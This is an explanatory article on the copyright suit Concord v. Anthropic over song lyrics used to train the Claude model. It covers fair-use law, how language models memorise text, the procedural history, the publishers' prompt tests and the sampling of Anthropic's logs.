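# Concord v. Anthropic: deciding whether training Claude on song lyrics is fair use

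## The lawsuit and the law needed to follow it

Eight music publishing companies of Universal Music Group, Concord and ABKCO ("the publishers") sued Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, in October 2023. In the lawsuit, *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC*, they say Anthropic infringed their copyrights in the lyrics of 499 songs (the "works in suit"), both by copying the lyrics to train Claude and by letting Claude reproduce them for users. The songs include ones performed by Beyoncé, the Rolling Stones and the Beach Boys, according to The News International's *Anthropic faces its next fair use test over song lyrics* (2026). Judge Eumi Lee of the federal district court in San Jose, California, is hearing the case.

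Anthropic's main defence is fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. Two other federal judges in California ruled on that defence in 2025, in the *Bartz* and *Kadrey* cases about books. Authors, news outlets and artists have brought dozens of similar suits and are waiting for more guidance. In March and April 2026 each side asked Lee to rule in its favour without a trial. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026) reported that she heard arguments on 21 October without ruling. She held a further hearing on 30 October. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic I*, a web page that tracks the case, lists the opinion as pending.

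The publishers filed a second suit against Anthropic in January 2026, over more than 20,000 songs. Lawyers call the 2023 case *Concord I* and the 2026 case *Concord II*. Music Business Worldwide's *UMG, Concord, and ABKCO file new motion* (2026) reports that the publishers are seeking over $3 billion in the second suit in statutory damages, which are set by law and don't require proof of the actual loss. A judge dismissed the claims in *Concord II* in early November 2026 but allowed the publishers to amend and refile them, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

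### What a music publisher owns

A recorded song usually carries two copyrights. One covers the musical composition, which the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration of Musical Compositions and Sound Recordings* defines as the music and any accompanying words. Its authors are generally the composer and the lyricist. The other copyright covers the sound recording, whose author is the performer or the producer. A cover of an old song is a new recording of the same composition.

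Music publishers typically hold the rights to compositions, while record labels hold the rights to recordings. *Concord I* concerns only the lyrics of compositions. Publishers find and develop songwriters, negotiate licences for their songs, and collect and pay out royalties. They also earn money from licensing lyrics. Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) describes licences to the lyric aggregators LyricFind and Musixmatch, which pass the words on to search engines such as Google, and to Genius, Spotify and Apple Music. Other licences cover sheet music, karaoke products and greeting cards.

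### How a language model learns from text, and why it can repeat it

Claude is a large language model, a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its core is a neural network. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), a report on AI training, describes such a network as a mathematical function that turns inputs into outputs. A large collection of numbers, called parameters or "weights", determines what output each input produces. The Office gives the example of the function 2x + 5, where the parameters are 2 and 5 and an input of 3 gives 11. With parameters of 4 and 7, the same input gives 19. A modern network has billions of parameters.

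The weights start out random, so the output is meaningless at first. The developer feeds the network an example, measures how far its output was from the right answer, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have brought it closer. In a language model, the examples are stretches of text and the right answer is the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. Given the nursery rhyme line "Twinkle, twinkle, little", the network assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. If "star" gets a low probability, the adjustment raises it. The developer repeats this over an enormous amount of text. PPC Land's *US Copyright Office releases major AI training report amid intensifying copyright debate* quotes the Office as saying that current performance depends on "internet-scale" data, "including large amounts of entire works". This long first phase is called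 pretraining. In a shorter second phase, called fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on selected examples so that it responds the way the developer wants.

Training is meant to produce a model that generalises, which means it has picked up patterns it can apply to sentences nobody has written before. But training measures how well the network predicts the exact words of the training text, and for a passage that appears many times, the best possible prediction is the passage itself. Researchers call the result memorisation. Each token the model generates becomes part of the input for the next one, so a model that has memorised a lyric can continue from the first line through the rest of the song. Output that repeats training text word for word, or nearly so, is called regurgitation.

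Memorisation is well documented in language models. *Ghost in the Encoder* (2026), a paper on music-generating AI, reviews earlier work in which researchers used specially designed prompts to extract private information, and even whole copyrighted books, from language models. It also cites research showing that duplicates in the training set make such copying more likely. Popular lyrics therefore seem likely to be memorised, since they are short and the same words appear on many websites, though this is an inference and not evidence about any particular song. Models do not retain everything they are trained on, and *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) claims only that researchers can extract "at least some" copyrighted works verbatim. Because a model usually picks its words according to probabilities, the same prompt may produce a lyric on the first attempt and not on the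 second.

Developers try to prevent regurgitation with guardrails, such as output filters and extra training to refuse certain requests. An output filter does not affect copies the developer made during training.

### Where the copying happens

Copyright law restricts copying, so it matters when the developer makes a copy. The Copyright Office's report went through the development process stage by stage. The account below comes from two summaries of that report, PPC Land's and Jones Day's *US Copyright Office Issues Guidance on Generative AI Training* (2025).

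1. **Collection.** The developer downloads text to its own servers. The publishers say that Anthropic got lyrics partly by "scraping" websites with automated crawlers and partly from ready-made datasets, including Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages.
2. **Preparation.** The developer converts the files into usable formats and assembles them into datasets, which creates further copies.
3. **Training.** The developer copies the dataset to fast storage and then shows it to the model in batches, making a temporary copy of each batch.
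4. **The model itself.** If the weights have memorised protected text, the weights might themselves count as a copy or an adaptation of it. The Office put this as a possibility.
5. **Output.** A user types a prompt, and the model generates text that may reproduce a work in whole or in part.

The company does all the work of building the model internally, before any customer is involved. The model then produces output when a customer or someone else enters a prompt. Much of the argument in *Concord I* depends on whether to treat training and output as one use of the lyrics or two.

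### The rights that copyright gives

The Copyright Act sits in the U.S. Code's *Title 17*, and section 106 gives a copyright owner six exclusive rights. Only the owner may do the following, or authorise others to do it:

- reproduce the work in copies;
- prepare derivative works based on it, such as translations, arrangements and abridgements;
- distribute copies to the public;
- perform the work publicly;
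- display it publicly;
- perform a sound recording publicly by digital audio transmission.

The publishers rely on reproduction, derivative works, distribution and display.

The House committee report on the 1976 Act explains how these rights work, and several of its points bear on AI. A single act can violate more than one of the rights. Copying a substantial part of a work is enough to infringe, and so is close imitation, provided that the copier takes the author's expression and not just the ideas. A reproduction has to be fixed in a form that lasts for "more than transitory duration", so words that only appear on a screen may be a display without being a reproduction. A derivative work has to incorporate part of the original, so music inspired by a novel would not normally infringe the novel's copyright. By the same reasoning, if Claude writes a new song about heartbreak that borrows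 no protected expression from any existing lyric, that song does not infringe by itself. The publishers object to such songs too, but mainly as part of their argument about market harm.

To prove direct infringement, a plaintiff must show that it owns a valid copyright and that the defendant itself violated one of the exclusive rights without permission. Courts also require volitional conduct, meaning that the defendant must be the one who causes the copying. Secondary infringement is liability for someone else's infringement, such as a user's. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), the publishers originally sued on both grounds. They added a claim that Anthropic had removed copyright management information, which includes details such as the title, author and copyright notice that accompany a work.

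### Fair use, and who has to prove it

The best-known exception to the rights in section 106 is section 107 of the same title of the U.S. Code. It provides that fair use of a work "is not an infringement of copyright", and lists criticism, comment, news reporting, teaching, scholarship and research as examples. To decide whether a particular use is fair, a judge has to consider four factors.

1. **The purpose and character of the use.** The judge looks at why the defendant copied the work, whether the use was commercial, and whether it was "transformative", meaning that it had a further purpose or a different character from the original's.
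2. **The nature of the copyrighted work.** The judge considers how close the work lies to the creative expression that copyright chiefly protects.
3. **The amount used.** The judge considers how much of the work the defendant took, and how important that part was to the whole.
4. **The effect on the market.** The judge considers what the use does to the potential market for the work, or to its value.

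Judges have no formula for weighing these factors. The House committee wrote that "no real definition of the concept has ever emerged" and that courts must decide each case on its own facts. It said, for instance, that judges should consider whether a use is commercial, but that the answer is not conclusive. The Supreme Court requires judges to consider the four factors together, in light of the purposes of copyright. It has also told them, most recently in its 2023 *Warhol* decision, to examine the specific use the plaintiff challenges. A judge could therefore find that copying lyrics to train a model was fair but reproducing them for a customer was not.

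Fair use is an affirmative defence, which means a defendant who proves it escapes liability even if the plaintiff proves ownership and copying. Concord Music Group and the other publishers point out that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose decisions bind Judge Lee, "unequivocally" put the burden of proving fair use on the party claiming it in *Dr. Seuss Enterprises v. ComicMix* (2020). Here that party is Anthropic, so if the evidence on fair use were evenly balanced after a trial, Anthropic would lose on that defence.

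### Ruling without a trial

Trials settle disputed facts, so a judge can rule without one when no important facts are in dispute. Rule 56 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows this ruling, called summary judgment, when there is no genuine dispute about any material fact and the law entitles one side to win. A fact is material if it could change the outcome, and a dispute about it is genuine if a reasonable jury could side with either party. If the two sides disagreed about which day a crawler visited a lyrics site, the judge could probably leave that dispute unresolved because the date would not change the outcome. Courts can decide fair use on summary judgment, and the publishers cite the Ninth Circuit's 2008 decision in *Leadsinger v. BMG Music Publishing* to support this.

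The publishers moved for summary judgment on 23 March 2026 and attached a list of 218 facts that they call undisputed. Anthropic opposed the motion and filed its own on 20 April. The judge considers each of these cross-motions separately, reading the evidence in the way most favourable to the side opposing that motion. Lee could therefore deny both and send the case to trial. Because Anthropic bears the burden of proving fair use, it can win on that issue without a trial only if its evidence is so strong that no reasonable jury could reject the defence. The publishers can win on it by showing that Anthropic lacks the evidence to support the defence.

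The publishers' motion is also narrower than Anthropic's. They ask for partial summary judgment that Anthropic directly infringed the works in suit and that its copying was not fair use. If they won on both points, the court would still have to deal with damages and with Anthropic's other defences, which the publishers say have no merit. According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026), Anthropic seeks judgment on fair use, responsibility for Claude's outputs, secondary infringement and copyright management information. If Lee granted the whole motion, Anthropic would win the case without a trial.

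### The questions Judge Lee has to answer

It makes sense to take the questions in order, since several of them depend on the answer to an earlier one.

1. **What is before the court?** Lee has to establish which claims remain and which kinds of Claude output her ruling must cover. At the 30 October hearing she complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of output, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.
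2. **Did anyone copy the lyrics, and if so, who?** Training and output need separate answers, because Anthropic chose to train Claude but a user types the prompt that leads to an output.
3. **What was the purpose of the copying?** The sides disagree about whether Anthropic used the lyrics to teach Claude language in general, or to make it able to supply lyrics and write competing ones.
4. **What harm did the market suffer?** The publishers allege lost licence fees for lyrics, lost licence fees for AI training, and competition from AI-written songs.
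5. **How do the four factors balance?** Lee has to weigh purpose and market harm together with the creative nature of lyrics and the amount that Anthropic copied, and decide whether the undisputed facts allow only one answer.

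## Settling what is before the judge

Two of the four claims the publishers brought in *Concord I* remain. One is that Anthropic directly infringed the lyrics, both in training Claude and in Claude's output. The other is that Anthropic removed copyright management information from the lyrics. The publishers dropped their secondary infringement claims in spring 2026, as Anthropic was about to file its motion for summary judgment. Lee is also hearing two newer lyrics suits against Anthropic that raise some of the same issues, but her summary judgment ruling will not decide those suits.

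### From Tennessee to California

The publishers originally filed the case in federal court in Tennessee. Justia's *Concord Music Group, Inc. et al v. Anthropic PBC*, an online copy of the docket, shows that Judge Waverly Crenshaw issued an opinion there on 24 June 2024 and that the California court received the file two days later. The publishers had also asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that restrains a defendant while the case is pending. After waiting for a ruling, they filed a motion asking about the status of that request.

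In August 2024 Anthropic asked the California court to dismiss the claims about secondary infringement and copyright management information, and it challenged them again in 2025. Anthropic did not challenge the direct infringement claim in either motion. The cross-motions for summary judgment are therefore Lee's first chance to rule on that claim, which is central to the case.

### The refused injunction

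When Lee ruled on the injunction on 25 March 2025, the request concerned only training, because the two sides had agreed in January that Anthropic would keep its guardrails on output. The publishers wanted her to stop Anthropic from training future models on lyrics they owned or controlled, as Music Business Worldwide's *UMG's AI training injunction request shot down by judge in Anthropic lawsuit* reported.

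Lee thought the injunction request was too vague, calling its scope "elusive and poorly defined" (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic Beats Publishers' Injunction Bid in AI Music Suit*, 2025). The publishers control rights in millions of compositions but could not tell her how many songs the injunction would cover, and she saw "no manageable process" for enforcing it. To comply, Anthropic would need to know which lyrics to keep out of its training data.

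She also found that the publishers had not shown irreparable harm, which is harm that a later award of money could not repair. They had argued that training damaged their reputation and the market for their lyrics, including the market for licences to train AI. But Anthropic owes them no licence fee for training if training is fair use. Lee said whether it is fair use was "an open question", in a passage that Sookman (2025) quotes at length in *AI copyright litigation recent legal developments*. She said the publishers were in effect asking her "to define the contours of a licensing market for AI training" before anyone had answered that question.

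The refusal was a defeat for the publishers, because Anthropic could go on training while the case continued. But Lee did not decide fair use, and her objection about licensing was partly about timing. She now has to decide whether the training was fair use.

### The claims Lee dismissed and then revived

On 26 March 2025, a day after refusing the injunction, Lee dismissed three of the four claims and gave the publishers permission to rewrite them. Two were for secondary infringement, either contributory, which means knowingly helping or encouraging someone else to infringe, or vicarious, which means profiting from someone else's infringement while failing to use a power to stop it. Both require a direct infringer, and the publishers had not clearly alleged that there was one. According to MLex's *Anthropic wins dismissal of US claims in copyright case* (2025), they had described what unidentified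 users "can" do with Claude, not what any user had done. The third claim, about copyright management information, failed because the publishers had not specifically alleged that Anthropic removed the information intentionally, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic scores dismissal of secondary liability DMCA CMI claims of Concord Music* (2025).

The publishers filed an amended complaint in April 2025, and Anthropic again moved to dismiss the same three claims. This time Lee refused, giving her reasons in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2025), dated 6 October. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they make the claim plausible, so Lee was not deciding whether Anthropic had done what the publishers alleged.

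On contributory infringement, Anthropic argued only that the publishers had not plausibly alleged knowledge. The publishers based part of their answer on Anthropic's guardrails against copying. They alleged that Anthropic built the guardrails after finding specific cases in which Claude reproduced lyrics, and that it collected users' prompts and Claude's answers to improve them. They also alleged that Anthropic received a notice whenever a prompt triggered the guardrails and studied how users evaded them. Lee held that these allegations, if true, showed actual knowledge of specific infringements, so the claim survived. Anthropic said the allegations were "not true", and Lee replied that it could contest the facts later.

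The dispute over vicarious infringement was about whether Anthropic benefits financially from the infringement. The publishers alleged that Anthropic is paid when a user asks for lyrics and again when Claude supplies them through its API, which connects Claude to other companies' software. They also alleged that the lyrics help attract customers. Lee accepted this as a direct financial interest, as she had in March.

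### The piracy claims and *Concord II*

While that motion was pending, the publishers tried to expand the case. Judge William Alsup's rulings in *Bartz*, a lawsuit book authors had brought against Anthropic, described the company's use of BitTorrent, a system for sharing files directly between users' computers. Someone who downloads a file over BitTorrent usually uploads pieces of it to other users at the same time. The publishers therefore asked, in Concord Music Group's *Motion for Leave to File a Second Amended Complaint* (2025), filed on 11 August, to add a claim for unlawful distribution and to extend their existing copying claim to the downloads. Lee refused on 8 October, two days after she had let the other claims proceed, according to PayAuthors' *Judge denies music publishers' request to add BitTorrent claims* (2026).

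The publishers responded with a new lawsuit, *Concord II*, on 28 January 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Music Publishers File Fresh Anthropic AI Suit With Piracy Claim* (2026) notes that it contains the piracy claim they had been unable to add to the first case. It also names two of Anthropic's founders as defendants, chief executive Dario Amodei and Benjamin Mann. Concord Music Group (2026) and the other publishers told the court that the suit covers not only BitTorrent but also training and output for the models Anthropic developed after *Concord I* began. For that part they list 20,517 works, none of which is at issue in the first case.

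The demand could exceed $3 billion because it covers so many works. US law allows statutory damages of up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, which comes to about $3.08 billion for 20,517 works. At the same rate, the 499 works in *Concord I* come to about $75 million. The publishers would have to prove wilfulness to get the maximum, and the ordinary range is much lower.

In August 2026 Anthropic and Amodei each asked Lee to dismiss parts of *Concord II*. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers' $3B lyrics suit* (2026) describes both motions. Anthropic challenged the claim that Claude reproduces lyrics in its output, saying the complaint "lacks even a single example of any allegedly infringing output". It asked for that claim to be dismissed "with prejudice", meaning the publishers could not bring it again. It also challenged the claim about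 copyright management information. Amodei argued that he could not be a direct infringer because the publishers had alleged no copying by him personally. He did not challenge a separate claim that he had contributed to infringement by others. The publishers opposed dismissal at the end of the month, calling the challenges "thin", according to Law360's *Music Publishers Fight To Keep $3B Anthropic IP Case Alive*.

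On 4 November 2026 the publishers lost on Anthropic's motion to dismiss some of their claims, but they were given permission to amend. The claims that Anthropic torrented lyrics and copied works to train Claude probably survived, because Anthropic had not asked for their dismissal, although Law360's summary reads as if the whole suit had been dismissed. There seem to have been no reports of an amended complaint by early December.

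### The BMG suit

BMG, another large music publisher, filed a third suit on 17 March 2026, covering 493 compositions. In its *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), BMG alleges that Anthropic collected lyrics by scraping websites and by torrenting files from pirate libraries, and that it shared the pirated copies with others. Some of BMG's works are also at issue in the two *Concord* cases, which is possible because a song with several writers often has several publishers, each owning a share. This shared ownership could lead to disputes about who owns what.

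Anthropic asked Lee in October 2026 to dismiss part of BMG's amended complaint, including the claim about output from newer Claude models. According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks the court to dismiss BMG's lyrics-output claim* (2026), the hearing is set for 24 February 2027.

### What each side asks Lee to decide

The publishers' motion of 23 March 2026 covers only direct infringement and fair use. To win everything they seek on infringement, they must show that they own or control valid copyrights in all 499 works and that Anthropic copied those works both in training and in output.

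Anthropic's cross-motion of 20 April, which it corrected two days later, covers every claim that was then in the case.

| Issue | The publishers ask Lee to rule that | Anthropic asks Lee to rule that |
|---|---|---|
| Copying lyrics to train Claude | Anthropic directly infringed, and the copying was not fair use | the copying was fair use |
| Lyrics in Claude's output | Anthropic directly infringed, and the copying was not fair use | the person who prompts Claude, and not Anthropic, is the direct infringer |
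| Contributory and vicarious infringement | (no request) | Anthropic is not liable |
| Copyright management information | (no request) | the claim fails because the publishers have shown no removal |

The row on output covers three kinds of lyrics that Concord Music Group and the other publishers complain about: lyrics that Claude gave when a user directly asked for them, lyrics that it gave in response to other prompts, and "new" lyrics that it wrote after training on the publishers' songs. A ruling about verbatim copies would not necessarily settle the claim about new lyrics, which may copy no protected words.

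For six months the public could read only part of the argument. Heavy redactions in the first public version of the publishers' motion covered much of their account of how Anthropic gathered lyrics, trained Claude and added guardrails. The publishers rely on these facts to show what Anthropic meant to do with the lyrics. Both sides filed fuller public versions on 22 September 2026. PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026) identifies the publishers' version as docket number 808, and Anthropic's is number 842.

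### The withdrawn claims

Anthropic's motion was due on 20 April. On 19 April the publishers told Anthropic that they would not pursue contributory or vicarious infringement, and asked it to agree to a dismissal with prejudice. Anthropic did not agree. The next day the publishers dropped the claims anyway by filing Concord Music Group's *Publishers' Notice of Voluntary Dismissal of Counts II and III with Prejudice* (2026).

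They gave no reason in the notice. A likely reason is *Cox v. Sony*, a Supreme Court decision of 25 March 2026 about an internet provider whose customers had pirated music. Wieduwilt, in *Music publishers drop vicarious claim against Anthropic after Cox ruling*, says that the unanimous decision narrowed secondary liability and that other copyright owners have since retreated from such claims too. The timing is still odd, because the decision was nearly four weeks old when the publishers acted, as Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *On same day Anthropic's summary judgment motion is due* (2026) pointed out.

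Anthropic asked for judgment on the claims even though the publishers no longer wanted them. Dismissal with prejudice would already have protected it from facing the same claims again over the same songs, but a judgment could also have given it a reasoned decision to cite in other cases. A plausible inference is that Anthropic wanted such a decision because *Concord II* then contained a vicarious infringement claim that Lee described as resting on "nearly verbatim allegations".

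Lee addressed this on 24 April in the *Order Regarding Temporary Stay of Related Actions* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). She explained that the publishers had used the wrong procedure. Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a plaintiff dismiss a whole action, but a plaintiff who wants to drop individual claims has to amend the complaint under Rule 15. She told the parties to try to agree by 15 May. If they did, they also had to confirm that the agreement disposed of Anthropic's request for judgment on those claims. If they did not, the publishers would have to ask her for permission to amend.

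In May the publishers filed a second amended complaint without the secondary claims, as Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Concord Music v. Anthropic I Second Amended Complaint* (2026) reported. Lee should therefore have no secondary claims left to decide. The publishers also dropped the vicarious claim from *Concord II*, but without prejudice, so they could try to revive it.

One remaining question is whether Anthropic or the user copies the lyrics in Claude's output, and the withdrawal makes the answer more important. Until April, the publishers could argue that even if users copied the lyrics, Anthropic was liable for helping them or profiting from them. They have now given up that argument in *Concord I*. If Lee decides that the user is the direct infringer, the publishers' infringement claim over output fails, however much Anthropic knew about what users were doing. That decision would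 not affect their claim over training, because Anthropic made those copies itself.

### Why the hearing moved to October

In the same order, Lee paused all three lyrics cases for about 90 days on her own initiative, because she wanted time to sort out the withdrawn claims and coordinate the overlapping cases. Anthropic had asked for an indefinite pause, and only in *Concord II*. Lee rejected that request because she thought it would delay a resolution of the three cases, and because the newer suit raised claims that the first would not settle.

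The summary judgment hearing therefore moved from 15 July to 21 October. The publishers' last brief was now due on 17 August and Anthropic's on 8 September. Lee also told the parties to say whether she could rule on summary judgment before resolving any disputes with BMG over ownership, which is part of what the publishers must prove. For *Concord II*, she suggested that the parties could first litigate a sample of representative songs, since few courts could examine 20,000 one by one.

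### Copyright management information

The second surviving claim in *Concord I* rests on two prohibitions in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, both in section 1202(b) of Title 17. One forbids intentionally removing or altering copyright management information without permission, and the other forbids distributing copies of a work while knowing that someone has removed or altered that information.

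Under either prohibition, the publishers must prove both that Anthropic acted intentionally or knew of the removal, and that it knew, or had reasonable grounds to know, that its conduct would "induce, enable, facilitate, or conceal" infringement. Some courts call this a "double-scienter" requirement, scienter being the legal term for a guilty state of mind. The requirement isn't met if a company deletes a copyright notice by accident, or deletes it deliberately but has no reason to think this will help anyone infringe.

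The allegations concern software meant to extract a web page's main text without the surrounding menus, advertisements and footers, which a developer may not want in its training data. The publishers say that Anthropic's founders compared two extraction tools, jusText and Newspaper. On a test page with footnotes, an owner's name and a "© 2019" notice, jusText kept all three and Newspaper removed them. The publishers quote a description of Newspaper's result as "a significant improvement", and allege that Anthropic chose Newspaper because it was better at removing such information.

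The publishers argue that removing copyright information from the lyrics could conceal infringement, because a model trained with the notices attached might reproduce them along with the words and so show where the words came from. They allege that some of Anthropic's founders knew that language models memorise and repeat training text. In October 2025 Lee found it plausible, on these allegations, that Anthropic had reason to know that removing the information would conceal its own infringement. Anthropic had objected that the allegations showed at most that it wanted to remove the information, not why. An obvious innocent explanation is that footers are clutter for a developer teaching a model ordinary language.

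Anthropic makes a more basic argument on summary judgment. MLex's *Anthropic argues using music lyrics to train AI is fair use* (2026) quotes it as saying that the publishers have failed to identify "a single work in suit" to support the claim after almost two years of discovery, the stage at which the parties exchange evidence. The publishers needed only a plausible account of what the tool did in 2025, but they now need evidence that would let a jury find that Anthropic removed copyright information. A test page shows what Newspaper can do, but the web page from which Anthropic took a particular lyric may never have had a copyright notice. The most direct proof would be a source page that contained the information and Anthropic's processed copy of that page without it.

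Two developments in the other suits could also affect this claim. In *Concord II* Anthropic argued that the law covers removal only from a complete work, which for these publishers would mean the whole composition, not just the words. If Lee accepted that argument on 4 November, the claim in *Concord I* has the same weakness, because it too concerns only the words. In its October motion against BMG, Anthropic relied on a Ninth Circuit ruling in a case against GitHub, the software platform. That ruling would bind Lee in all three lyrics suits. The publishers have not asked for summary judgment on this claim, so the best they can get from the present motions is a trial on it.

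## Deciding whether lyrics were copied, and by whom

Anthropic hardly contests that it copied the publishers' lyrics to train Claude. The dispute over direct infringement is mostly about Claude's output. The publishers have to show that Claude reproduced the lyrics and that Anthropic, not the person typing the prompt, made the copies. The output claim matters most if Lee finds that the training was fair use, because US law gives a copyright owner one award of statutory damages per work, however many times the defendant infringed it. If the publishers won on training for all 499 songs, also winning on output would not increase their statutory damages.

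### Ownership of the 499 songs

The publishers say they own or control valid copyrights in every work in the case. The usual proof is a registration certificate from the Copyright Office. If the owner registered the song within five years of publication, the court presumes under the Copyright Act that the copyright is valid and the facts on the certificate are true, unless the defendant produces evidence to the contrary. Ownership of older songs can be harder to prove, because the rights may have passed through several companies since the songwriter signed them away. Each song is a separate work, so a gap in the paperwork for one would remove only that song from the case.

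BMG owns shares in some of the same songs, but one co-owner can sue an infringer without the others. PayAuthors does not list ownership among the main arguments in Anthropic's cross-motion, so the publishers will probably prove ownership for most of the songs.

### Copying in training

Music Business Worldwide reports that Anthropic admits it trained at least one Claude model on a dataset containing the lyrics of at least 100 of the works in the suit. The publishers say that Anthropic doesn't deny that its training data includes their lyrics, and that it never asked for a licence. In its cross-motion, Anthropic wrote that it trained Claude on the lyrics along with billions of other copyrighted works.

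An admission about 100 songs does not prove that Anthropic copied 499. The publishers can partly fill the gap with evidence about Anthropic's sources, which included Common Crawl and The Pile, a public collection of text for training language models. They say both contain unauthorised copies of lyrics. Claude's output is also evidence. If Claude reproduces a whole lyric word for word without looking it up on the web, its training data almost certainly contained the words, because a model could not produce them by chance.

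Anthropic did not deny the copying in its reply brief of September 2026. According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic replies that it needed essentially all public web text* (2026), the company said it had collected nearly all the text publicly available on the internet without seeking out lyrics, which made up a tiny fraction of hundreds of billions of words. These points may help Anthropic on fair use, but they do not answer the claim of direct infringement, which does not require the copier to have wanted a particular song or even to have known it was there. Direct infringement does require volitional conduct, but that is not much of an obstacle here because Anthropic made these copies itself.

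The publishers also allege copying during fine-tuning, as Knowing Machines' *Concord v. Anthropic* notes. They cite a fine-tuning dataset that Anthropic published on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data. In this kind of fine-tuning, a reviewer picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and the developer adjusts the model to favor answers like the one chosen. According to the publishers, some prompts asked for lyrics to songs at issue in the case, and the reviewers chose answers that reproduced the words accurately over inaccurate ones. A reviewer looking for correct answers might have done the same without thinking about copyright. But if the allegation is right, people working for Anthropic saw particular lyrics and marked their reproduction as the better answer, which could also help the publishers show that Anthropic is responsible for the output.

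### The publishers' prompt tests

To prove that Claude's output copied their lyrics, the publishers had investigators prompt Claude and compare its answers with the originals. Some prompts asked directly for a song's lyrics. Others asked indirectly, or asked for something derived from existing songs. The publishers say the direct requests produced verbatim or near-verbatim copies of the lyrics to all 499 songs. They say dozens of the other prompts also produced their lyrics, and that Claude frequently named the song it was copying.

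Claude would supply the lyrics to songs including Beyoncé's "Halo" on request, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Agrees to Stop Claude Chatbot's Ability to Spit Out Lyrics*. Complete Music Update (2024) quotes another prompt from the publishers' original complaint, "Write me a song about the death of Buddy Holly". The prompt mentioned neither Don McLean nor his song "American Pie", but Claude's answer allegedly copied from the song. The publishers describe some of the derivative output as "mashups and mangled copies" of their lyrics.

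The publishers' linguistics expert, Professor Robert Leonard, separately compared Claude's output with the lyrics and found "substantially verbatim overlap". The publishers must prove that the words came from their songs, which courts will infer when two texts are "strikingly similar", and that the output contains a substantial amount of protected expression. Leonard's comparison helps with both. A complete lyric easily satisfies both, but the garbled versions are harder because Lee would have to decide how much of the original wording remains in each. The comparison cannot show who caused the copying or how often it happens.

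The results apply only to the versions of Claude that the investigators used. The examples in the original complaint must have come from Claude 2 or an earlier model, because Claude 2 was Anthropic's newest model in October 2023. Anthropic has since released many more models and strengthened its guardrails.

The score of 499 out of 499 is also limited evidence of how Claude behaves in ordinary use. The publishers control millions of compositions and chose which ones to sue over. If they chose songs that Claude had already reproduced, a perfect score was guaranteed and can't be used to estimate what share of the whole catalogue Claude would reproduce.

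The number of attempts also matters, because the same prompt can give different answers. If a prompt has probability *p* of producing a lyric, the probability of getting the lyric at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With a prompt that works 5% of the time, 20 attempts give a 64% chance of getting the lyric. So one successful attempt proves that Claude could reproduce the lyric, but not that it usually would.

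Anthropic therefore had good reason to want the investigators' prompts, including any that failed. It asked for information about them in 2025, and the publishers objected that the request was far too broad and that the law protects material lawyers prepare for litigation. Law360's *Did AI Co. Anthropic's Expert Cite AI-Hallucinated Study?* (2025) describes the argument at a hearing on 13 May before Susan van Keulen, the magistrate judge who handles disputes over evidence in the case. The publishers relied on *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a case brought by book authors that had involved a similar dispute. Van Keulen called Anthropic's requests "quite vast" but doubted that *Tremblay* was a close match, and she did not rule that day.

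The publishers may be able to prove infringement without evidence about ordinary users. They argue that a defendant who supplies copies to a plaintiff's investigator is liable for those copies, and they cite decisions by federal trial judges, which do not bind Lee. In one, a 2018 case about the TickBox video-streaming device, the judge accepted an investigator's repeated access to the plaintiffs' films as sufficient evidence that the device's users had access too.

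The comparison with TickBox works better for some prompts than for others. Anyone who wanted the words of "Halo" would probably type much the same request as an investigator, so a successful test is fairly good evidence of what ordinary users would have received. The evidence is weaker if the investigator had to experiment with the wording. Anthropic complained early in the case that the publishers had used their prompts "to engineer the facts on which this lawsuit is based", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic trained its AI to rip off copyrighted lyrics, music publishers allege*. It also argued that real users would have no reason to ask Claude for lyrics, since many websites provide them free.

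### What real users received

Anthropic's own records of prompts and outputs are better evidence of ordinary use. There were too many to hand over in full, so in spring 2025 the sides argued over how large a sample Anthropic should produce. Anthropic offered 1 million prompts with their outputs, and the publishers wanted 24.4 million. Van Keulen ordered 5 million, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge van Keulen strikes part of Anthropic's Olivia Chen's declaration* (2025) reported.

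The two sides disagreed about how precise the estimate should be. Anthropic would accept a relative margin of error of 25%, but the publishers' expert wanted 5%. Suppose lyrics appear in 60 of every million exchanges. The estimate would typically fall between 45 and 75 with a 25% margin, and between 57 and 63 with a 5% margin. For rare events, the margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so a margin one-fifth as large takes about 25 times as many records. That is roughly the ratio between the two proposed sample sizes. By the same arithmetic, 5 million records give a margin of about 11%.

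The figures also suggest how rare both sides expected the relevant exchanges to be. At the usual 95% confidence level, the relative margin of error for a rare event is about 1.96/√(*np*), where *n* is the number of records and *p* is the share of them that contain the event. Anthropic's proposal and the publishers' both imply a *p* of about 6 in 100,000. This is a reconstruction of a planning assumption, and the true rate may have been quite different. If the assumption was about right, the 5 million records would contain around 300 relevant exchanges. Even such a small share could amount to a lot of lyrics on a service with many millions of conversations.

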